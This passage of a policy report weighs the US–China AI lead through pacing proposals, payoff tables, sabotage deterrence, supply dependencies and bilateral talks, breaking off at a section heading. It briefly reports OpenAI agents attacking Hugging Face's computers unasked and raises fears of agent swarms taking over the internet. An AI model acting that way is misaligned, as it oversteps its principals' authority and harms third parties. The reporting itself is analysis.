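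The American atomic monopoly did very little to compel the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more accommodating at talks in London in September 1945, but their foreign minister was as stubborn as before. The monopoly also didn't prevent communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or Soviet forces from blockading West Berlin that June. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, and the airlift did more than the bombers to end it.

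The American nuclear monopoly did not lead to a treaty either. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, since the plan would have stopped its programme while the Americans still had their weapons and their knowledge. The two countries' main agreements came later, with a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and limits on missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly as many as the United States.

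The American nuclear monopoly may still have prevented some Soviet actions. Stalin's forces never fired on the Berlin airlift. When he approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, the new Soviet bomb was one of the reasons to expect the Americans to stay out, according to a Soviet record of the talks. The bomb seems to have been better at deterring new attacks than at reversing what a rival had already done.

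The American arsenal was also small, at about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. The first Soviet test ended the monopoly in 1949, but the United States kept a much larger arsenal for more than a decade, and Soviet bombers could not seriously threaten American cities for several years. A Chinese model that matched Mythos would also end a monopoly without making the two sides equal if China had a ninth as many chips as the United States to run it on.

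An AI lead is weaker than the American nuclear monopoly was, because the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, while Chinese labs always have models about as good as the American ones of some months earlier. China also has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked during the monopoly, so it should be harder to coerce, unless AI can make those weapons ineffective.

Other differences make an AI lead more useful than the atomic lead was. Presidents found the bomb too terrible to use after 1945, but governments can use AI every day to protect networks, break into them or speed up research. AI may also speed up the work on its successor, which the bomb could not do. The atomic history is therefore fair evidence that a lead of a few years doesn't give a country control over its rival's behaviour, but poor evidence about what a country can gain from using AI.

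### Pacing and the lead

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing, or deliberately slowing, the development of frontier models. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of the AI company Hugging Face without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved the same way could take over the entire internet. He thought that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

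Amodei's proposal starts with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this proposal into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

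Amodei wrote that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. His essay therefore also calls for stricter chip controls, better protection against theft and action against distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises. The "extra year or two" is about the same as Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months. That may be the best available reason for the range, since a lead of that length would let the United States take the extra time without Chinese cooperation.

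The United States now leads by six or seven months. Under the November proposal, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With two such models a year, the waits would add up to four to six months a year. If China didn't slow at all, they would use up a seven-month lead in 14 to 21 months. This probably overstates the time lost, because researchers could keep working with the older model during each wait.

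All of these calculations assume that the speed of China's AI progress doesn't depend on America's. tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question is how the gap would change if the United States slowed, and they separate what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from American work. The table shows how many months a seven-month lead would last under two invented assumptions about that split.

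| American pace compared with now | China's pace doesn't change | Half of China's progress depends on America's |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 56 months |
| Half | 14 months | 28 months |
| Complete pause | 7 months | 14 months |

ChinaTalk estimates that drafting roughly halves the gap, but that doesn't establish that half of China's month-to-month progress comes from drafting. The right-hand column shows how much it matters whether this is true.

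### Two ways to slow down

In December 2026, ChinaTalk compared two kinds of slowdown and concluded that the United States could slow down alone with less risk to its lead than most people think.

The government could limit the inputs to AI development, for example by capping the computing power that labs use for research or restricting the use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up a good part of the lead, but not all of it. Each further step in AI ability takes several times as much computing power, so a lab that gave up half of its chips would keep some of its lead. Under the Institute for Progress's rule for converting computing power into months, halving the chips would gradually shorten the lead by 3.25 months, from about 6.5 to about three, where it would stay if nothing else changed. Cutting the chips to a quarter would eliminate the lead.

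Parrack is more optimistic and estimates that a leading American lab typically has 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. By that estimate, the American lab could keep up with the Chinese one using less than a third of its own chips, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. The argument has a gap, because Chinese labs have been improving almost as fast as American ones with far fewer chips, partly by copying American work. An American lab that only matched their computing power would fall behind until Chinese labs began to run short of American work to copy.

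Labs could also keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each new model. In ChinaTalk's example, if drafting is worth about six months to China and American labs hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The true gap might hold or even widen. But the gap between public models would look smaller, and politicians would probably react to that one, as many people did when Kimi K3 came out in July.

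ChinaTalk points out that delayed release isn't really pacing, because the models inside the labs keep getting stronger. A delay would give outside testers more time and keep dangerous abilities from criminals for longer. It would do little about the danger that most worries Amodei, since OpenAI's agents did their damage before any public release. Defenders like Firefox's developers would also have to wait for the models unless they were among the selected partners.

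Both arguments depend on China needing American models and chips, and some evidence that it does emerged in the autumn. Z.ai missed its November release target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American defences against distillation have improved, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its rented computing power abroad, which could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Both accounts come from anonymous sources, and flagship models often run late for ordinary reasons.

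Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expects defences against distillation and limits on chips to take effect at different times. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that the defences first affect the later stage of training, where labs refine a model for particular tasks, while the chip limits affect the huge first stage that flagship models need. An American slowdown in 2027 could therefore rely on the defences at first and on the chip limits later.

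ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. The six months in the title refer to a lead in computing power, not in models. By the Institute for Progress's rule of thumb, losing that third would put China only about two months further behind in models. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce its rule, since Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang a week after the rule appeared.

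A theft could wipe out the time all these measures gain. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) points out that a stolen automated researcher would leave American labs with no lead to use for safety work. Because of this danger, Parrack argues for slowing down now to give the labs time to improve their security.

### How much lead is enough?

Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, though none could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian thinks the problem is largely psychological. All year, measurements have put Chinese models months behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up because they worry that its talent, electricity or data will suddenly make a difference.

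Qian finds that most of these worries would matter little during a slowdown. China's extra electricity, for example, is of little use without more chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China's mass of raw data is most useful for the first stage of training, which took about 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and should take about 7% by late 2026. Qian sees a danger that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

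David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. The same could be said of an 18-month lead, so by this reasoning no lead is ever large enough for the United States to give up any of it.

American labs that ran at half speed for a year would lose six months of their lead if China kept its present pace, and three months if half of China's progress depended on theirs. Published estimates of the gap differ by a couple of months either way, so a cautious planner would keep at least three more months in reserve for error. The slowdown would then require a lead of six to nine months, which is roughly what the United States has now. Two years at half speed would require 9 to 15 months, more than the current US lead in public models. A slowdown that relied on Chinese restraint would require a smaller lead.

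We can't tell from these numbers whether slowing down is worthwhile. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, think the case for it depends on whether companies are close to fully automating AI research and whether that would be as dangerous as their employees say. They want the government to prepare the means now and decide later whether to slow down. That is sensible if the preparations, such as better security and inspections, would be useful even without a slowdown.

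### What a bigger lead might lead to

A country that gains a longer lead may use it to go faster. According to Qian, some people in Washington want to widen the gap partly by pushing American AI forward, including through AI self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, similarly criticizes Amodei's essay for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These goals are compatible if the lead grows because China loses access to chips and American models, but they conflict if it grows because American labs speed up.

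The lead is also a national one, but the companies that would decide whether to slow down compete with each other. If Anthropic slows down, it may stay ahead of Moonshot but fall behind OpenAI. Amodei accepts that companies need the government's help to coordinate, because some forms of agreement are legally difficult. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races to the front to set a good example on safety also gives its rivals a reason to race.

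American labs have a mixed record of using their lead for caution. Epoch AI put the American lead at 14 months in May 2024, and no leading American lab slowed down. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic did use some of its lead for caution, by giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the September call to slow down with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Under that policy, another six months of lead would probably go into staying further ahead.

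A lead may also provoke the rival. Pruet and colleagues reason that a country permanently behind has little to gain from attacking if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, because it can live with being behind. If its leaders expect AI to give the leading country a decisive advantage suddenly, they may think waiting is more dangerous than acting. In the extreme case, they might attack the leading country's data centres. Milder reactions include seizing an asset while they still can or refusing any agreement.

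The Cold War is another example of this. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to Minval Politika. It had about four. The United States then built hundreds of its own, and in 1962 Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for being so far behind. The lead that Americans had built out of fear thus helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the period.

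Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled the choice facing each side in a race, according to The New Indian Express. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, which is what Amodei fears. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply doesn't stop it. The model leaves out the possibility that a chip shortage would slow the sprint, but it suggests that Amodei's plan needs Beijing to be afraid of the technology as well as short of chips. The early Chinese response wasn't encouraging. The state-run Global Times called the September essay an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

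Beijing's reaction to a long American lead will depend on what it thinks the lead can do. If Chinese leaders share Ding's view that AI will take decades to change the balance of power, they can wait. If they share Anthropic's view that new military capabilities can be in use within weeks, they would see an 18-month American lead as an emergency. People who expect a lot from a long lead therefore have more reason to worry about how China would respond.

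## When does neither side win?

By 2028 the United States and China could both have spent enormous sums on AI without either gaining lasting power over the other. Such a stalemate could happen with a long American lead, a short one or none at all. Five things could cause it: fast copying, dependence on each other's supplies, the threat of sabotage, limits to what AI can do, and a deal between the two governments. Any of these could break down, and some breakdowns would be much more dangerous than others.

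### A race that changes nothing

Suppose each country can race or hold back. Racing lowers a country's score by 2 points, to account for the money spent and the safety work skipped. A country that races alone gets ahead, which adds 5 points to its score and subtracts 5 from its rival's. If both race, neither gets ahead. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the American score first.

| | China holds back | China races |
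|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, +3 |
| **US races** | +3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, racing gives the United States 3 points instead of 0. If China races, racing cuts the American loss from 5 points to 2. China faces the same choice, so both race, and each loses 2 points without gaining on the other. Both would be better off if neither raced, but a country that held back alone would lose 5 points. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

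If American labs had so many more chips that the United States got ahead by 4 points even when both sides raced, the race would no longer leave both where they started. The bottom-right cell would become +2 for the United States and −6 for China. China would then lose slightly less by holding back (5) than by racing (6). But a government in that position would probably look for another option, such as cutting off its rival's supplies or attacking its data centres.

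Whether racing makes sense also depends on how much a country gains by getting ahead. If getting ahead added only 1 point to its payoff and racing still subtracted 2, both countries would do better to hold back. In practice they would still build a lot of AI, because it's useful at home even without a rival.

A stalemate is stable if a surprise, such as a rival's impressive new model, gives neither side a reason to do anything drastic. It is unstable if a side that fears falling behind can gain by acting first. Suppose a country that attacks its rival's AI projects loses 4 points, including from retaliation. If falling behind means losing 5 points, an attack makes sense only when the attacker is more than 80% sure that the rival is about to get ahead. If falling behind means losing 50 points, because leaders expect the winner to rule the world, an attack makes sense above 8%. The same weapons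 and models can therefore produce a stable or an unstable stalemate, depending on what leaders expect from AI.

### Following closely without passing

Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and by ChinaTalk's estimate they would be about twice as far behind without copying. According to the Hindustan Times, copying works so well now because American labs spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A lab that trains on a stronger model's answers gets many of the results without running most of the trials. For example, a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

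But a lab can only distill a model that already exists, so distillation keeps a follower close to the leader but doesn't let it get ahead. The history of the gap between American and Chinese models fits this. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, found that American companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Chinese labs still narrowed the gap, partly through distillation and partly through better algorithms of their own.

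This kind of stalemate is fairly stable because the follower benefits from the leader's progress. If the Chinese government sabotaged American labs, it would damage one of the best sources of training data for Chinese labs.

A stalemate could end if Chinese labs learned to make progress without distilling other companies' models. Zhang Yiming acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it had stopped distilling. If it catches up anyway, it will have the skills to go past the frontier.

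Faster progress could also end a stalemate, even if the gap in months stayed the same. By METR's figures, the length of software tasks that the best models can complete doubled about every three months between early 2024 and early 2026. At that pace, a follower six months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long as the leader can. If progress were twice as fast, they would be about a sixteenth as long. Researchers at Chinese labs also suspect that AI systems that build their successors will need sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation don't have.

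Fast copying also doesn't help if the leader can do something irreversible in the meantime. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said Mythos had left China facing "one-way transparency", in which the United States could find holes in Chinese systems but China could not see American ones. Goujon and colleagues point out that Chinese organisations can't fix the flaws Mythos finds until Chinese models catch up. If American agencies used that time to install hidden access that survived later repairs, China would still be worse off after its models caught up.

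Copying could well keep the gap short until 2028, since Chinese labs have done it for three years. The main threat to this strategy is tighter American defences combined with faster American progress, both of which began only in 2026.

### Each side can cut the other off

In the Rhodium study, which covers much more than models, Goujon and colleagues divide the technology behind AI into eight layers and convert market shares in each into scores from 0 to 4. Their group of American allies includes the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Taiwan and a few others.

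| Layer | United States | Its allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Telecoms networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices, such as phones, drones and robots | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

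With its allies, the United States leads in four layers and China in three, and they tie on AI models. Without its allies, the United States has a clear lead only in cloud infrastructure and applications. The score for models includes adoption as well as performance, so the two countries can tie even though a capability gap remains. Goujon and colleagues estimate that Chinese models have been 3 to 14 months behind since 2023. But Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and American ones 31%.

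Neither side can easily turn strength in one layer of AI, such as electricity or chips, into control of the rest. Goujon and colleagues expect China to have enough spare electricity by 2030 for data centres drawing 280 gigawatts. Chinese hardware needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing, so these would match about 110 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, which is still enough to equal American capacity. But China can't make enough chips to use that electricity. The United States has the chips but struggles to connect new data centres to the grid.

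Each side can also do the other serious harm. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. Nearly all of the strong magnets in electric motors, robots and chipmaking tools contain a little dysprosium or terbium, and China refines almost all of both. In October 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry announced that anyone in the world would need a licence to trade a magnet, or a product made with one, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1% of it. Beijing postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. The rule may be impossible to enforce in full, but enforcing it against a few companies could frighten the rest.

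The American threat would take longer to do damage but is perhaps as serious. South Korean and American companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and foreign toolmakers still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, which Congress is considering, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing controlled machines in Chinese factories. Without maintenance and spare parts, those machines would gradually wear out. China could respond by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which the toolmakers need.

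Market shares are a crude guide to how much harm a supplier could do by cutting off its customers. A country that assembles most of the world's phones can inconvenience its customers, while a single company that makes an irreplaceable machine can stop a whole industry. Market shares also don't show how soon the harm would begin. A mineral ban starts to hurt when stocks run out, perhaps within months, and a servicing ban takes longer.

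The world's dependence on Chinese rare earths and China's dependence on foreign chipmaking tools should both last past 2028. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years on average. China's five largest toolmakers have increased their domestic sales by 36% a year since mid-2024, while the five leading foreign suppliers' sales in China have fallen by 3% a year. If those rates held for the whole market, Chinese toolmakers would start to outsell foreign ones in China in about 2029, but they are much further behind in lithography.

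The stalemate would end if one side escaped its dependence on the other. Goujon and colleagues think China is the only country with a credible path to making almost everything itself. The United States depends on its allies, who account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that they and the US together score in semiconductors. If the Dutch and Japanese governments refused to go along with Washington, much of the American threat would disappear. Cutting off supplies also weakens the threat of doing it again, because the country that loses them starts building its own. Both governments therefore have a reason to keep threatening without acting. This is stable enough in ordinary times but would be less stable in a crisis over Taiwan.

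### Threatening to sabotage a winner

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a more deliberate kind of stalemate in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now heads AI at Meta. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out the reasoning. A country that alone had superintelligence would probably dominate the others, and every major power knows this. Each therefore watches its rivals' AI projects and will sabotage any that gets too close to superintelligence. If everyone expects sabotage, nobody makes a serious bid for dominance.

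*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks that escalate from hacking and secretly corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might be enough to make countries police their own projects. The name of this strategy, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), deliberately echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so a government using it has to know in time how close its rival is to success.

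The AI Frontiers article finds the biggest weakness here, in monitoring a rival's progress. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress can also come from new algorithms, which they can't see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. At least a dozen American labs are working on frontier models, often at several sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies could confirm it. Labs also use their best models before announcing them, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. A spy who can watch a rival's project can usually steal from it too, so the rival has good reason to keep spies out.

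As an invented example, suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that the rival really is about to achieve dominance. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80% of such years, but also in 10% of the years when nothing is wrong, so an alarm is right only about 30% of the time. If an attack does the attacker 4 points of harm, attacking on an alarm makes sense only when the rival's dominance would do more than about 13 points of harm. If leaders expect less harm than that, they won't attack and their threat is empty. Otherwise they will attack on every alarm, and about seven in ten attacks will hit a project that was not about to achieve dominance.

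Red lines are also hard to draw for AI. A missile launch is a single event that everyone recognises, but AI models improve gradually, and no agreed point separates an ordinary project from a bid for dominance. The AI Frontiers article gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, which Washington could mistake for a sprint to superintelligence. The article also describes how fear of an attack could lead to one, since each side knows it might be attacked if it looked close to success and so has a reason to attack first.

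Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND objected that threatening sabotage was "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that bidding for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Few people today regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but the article predicts that attitudes will adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence, which would once have sounded absurd. This is a reasonable answer about legitimacy, but it doesn't make alarms more accurate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a follow-up by one of the RAND critics, also argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

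The proposal's supporters want the two countries to talk, develop ways to verify each other's claims, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on a way to verify claims. Without verification, deterrence by sabotage would probably produce an unstable stalemate, which by 2028 is more likely to appear as a sudden crisis than as a settled arrangement.

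### Large advantages that decide nothing

Sabotage makes sense only if AI can give one country control over another. In half of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds it can't, because AI remains bounded. Segal notes that further progress will need different types of models and new breakthroughs, and may run into unexpected bottlenecks. But there could be a stalemate even if AI kept improving quickly and made both countries much richer, as long as the things that protect one from the other, such as nuclear submarines, distance and stocks of weapons, remained hard to overcome.

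Some evidence already suggests that a better model brings large benefits without shutting out the rival. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI while its developers' use grew rapidly, partly by sending routine work to Chinese open models. Other companies also do this and save expensive American models for the hardest jobs. Goujon and colleagues point out that switching models is far easier than replacing hardware, so the company with the best model can charge more for difficult work but can't easily lock in its customers.

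The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is an even odder example. Hugging Face first tried to use American models in its defence, but their safety guardrails blocked its requests. It then ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to contain the attack. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best American models, but it was good enough for the job and nobody else could switch it off.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason that a large AI advantage might not become dominance. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) reports that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States, meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". As long as China could still destroy American cities after any US first strike, the United States couldn't dictate terms to China, however good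 its AI models were.

An unexpected ability could end a stalemate. Goujon and colleagues think that better general reasoning, which made Mythos good at hacking, could also bring sudden gains in biology, chemistry or materials science. The most dangerous new ability would be finding submarines or mobile missiles. Models have improved too quickly for anyone to count on them stalling before 2028. The argument that AI's effects will still be limited by then therefore depends on how long it takes to build equipment and reorganise armies, and two years is a short time for either.

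A stable stalemate also requires leaders to believe that AI is bounded, which is harder to achieve. Segal observes that frontier labs hold most of the knowledge about what models can do, so breakthroughs may catch governments unprepared. If both governments share Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins, they may act as though dominance were possible even if it isn't, and destabilize a stalemate that should be stable.

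### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have discussed AI safety since 2023 but achieved little for most of that time. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk" (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". Later that year, in Peru, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

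Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that September produced the main written commitments. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in three sentences. It says the two countries will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has almost the same content but adds that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese summary calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

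More followed in November, mostly in speeches and interviews. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. On 20 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The declaration that the two leaders agreed to with Russia doesn't mention AI.

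| Subject | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written summaries, September | An agenda |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written summaries, September | A start date, a definition of an incident, and what each side must disclose |
| Comparing tests before release | Bessent's speech, November | Any joint text |
| Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent's interview, November | A joint text, a definition of "major", and any way to check |
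| AI always under human control | China's account of Xi's remarks, November | Any obligation |
| Limits on chips, training or capabilities | Nowhere | Everything |

The missing row at the bottom matters most for a stalemate. An agreement to hold back would move both countries from −2 to 0 in the payoff table, but either could then gain 3 points by racing in secret. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a cheat, the penalty would have to be more than 6 points to make cheating worse than complying on average. The commitments of 2026 include neither inspections nor penalties, and nobody has promised to hold back. Trump ruled out holding back after the September summit, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He has less reason to bargain away the American lead because he believes it is "at least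 a year, maybe a year and a half", about twice what measurements of public models show.

The incident channel could still help stabilize a stalemate that has other causes. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI. Only the accidents are easy to discuss, since a government would not report an attack it had planned.

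Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Even these results could be undone. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the American rule on rented computing power, issued days before the Shenzhen meeting. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments could plausibly have a working hotline by 2028, but a verified limit on AI development is implausible by then unless an accident frightens them both.

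### How one stalemate can break another

These conditions affect one another. Tighter rules on chips, tools and rented computing power are the obvious way for Washington to stop Chinese labs from following so closely, but they are also the measures most likely to make China withhold minerals. An American attempt to end the copying could therefore lead to a supply war, which would slow data centre construction in both countries.

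Governments that believe AI could be decisive have a reason to threaten sabotage, but they also have a reason to negotiate limits, because they have more to fear from losing. Which reason is stronger depends partly on whether each government can check what the other is doing. Better verification would make alarms more accurate and cheating riskier, so it would be useful whether a stalemate rests on deterrence or agreement.

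Automated AI research is the biggest threat to a stalemate because it could weaken several of the conditions for one at once. If AI systems were doing most of the work of improving AI by late 2027, a six-month gap would mean a much larger difference in ability, spies would have less time to notice a breakthrough, and each side would gain more from racing in secret. AI's potential would also look less limited each month. Dependence on supplies would change most slowly, since opening a mine or copying a lithography machine would take years even with a much better model.

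## How should these forecasts be judged?

At the end of 2028, readers will be able to compare how far Chinese models trail American ones with what forecasters expected. If the gap is seven months, a forecaster who gave a long lead a 70% chance did badly. Anthropic's good scenario would be harder to judge, because the company never said how likely it was and could reply that Washington had not done what the scenario assumed.

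### Accuracy and usefulness

A forecast is accurate if its stated chances came close to what happened, and useful if it led somebody to a better decision. These don't always go together. In 1972, Shell's planners expected the oil crisis about two years later than it came, but their scenarios still helped the managers who prepared for one.

CFG claims only that its scenarios are useful. It describes them as "not predictive" and chose its drivers by how much each could change large decisions, such as where billions of dollars of investment go. It also left out futures in which anyone can download a very powerful model and nobody misuses it on a large scale. It did so because policymakers have more to prepare for in the other futures, not because it thinks these unlikely. A reader who estimated the risk of misuse by counting CFG's futures would therefore greatly overestimate it.

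Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted *AI 2027* to be accurate and gave dates and quantities so that readers could check it. It is less clear how to judge Anthropic's paper, but its scenarios support a set of policies, so the fairest test is whether those policies would have the effects Anthropic expects.

A forecast's usefulness is hard to check because nobody knows what the decision-maker would otherwise have done. Six months after Anthropic published a paper asking for limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres, the Commerce Department imposed some. The paper may have made no difference, because the House had passed a bill with the same aim in January, before the paper came out.

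### How a good story misleads

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

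Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The invasion gave the second group a reason for a break that the first group had to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people estimated the chance of a break if the invasion happened, then didn't lower it enough to allow for the chance of no invasion.

Readers of Anthropic's good scenario could easily make the same mistake. The scenario needs at least six things to go right, from a willing Congress to continued failure by Chinese chipmakers. If each had an independent 80% chance, all six would happen only 26% of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 53%. These figures are probably a little low because the six aren't really independent. For example, a Congress that tightens the controls is also more likely to fund their enforcement. A long lead could also happen in other ways, such as American labs automating their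 research first, so it is more likely than Anthropic's particular scenario.

People are less likely to rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In one group, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When students were asked instead how many men out of 100 fitted each description, the share fell to 25%. It fell to 11% among students who also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55. A planner could ask colleagues to imagine 100 versions of the next two years and say in how many the American lead reaches 12 months, and in how many of those Congress acted.

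Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts. The main finding of his book *Expert Political Judgment* was that open-minded experts predict better than those who fit everything into one theory, but Econlib (2006) describes an exception near the end of the book. Tetlock had experts imagine a wider range of futures and write a full story for each, a technique that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. The experts ended up giving probabilities that added to more than one. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, the problem was worse among open-minded experts.

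Suppose a planner reads OpenAI's four scenarios one at a time, finds each fairly convincing, and gives them probabilities of 35%, 30%, 30% and 25%, which add up to 120%. Dividing each by 1.2 gives 29%, 25%, 25% and 21%, which add up to 100%. But the planner has still assigned no probability to a war over Taiwan or an even split of the market, because none of the four scenarios covers them.

### What defenders of scenarios say

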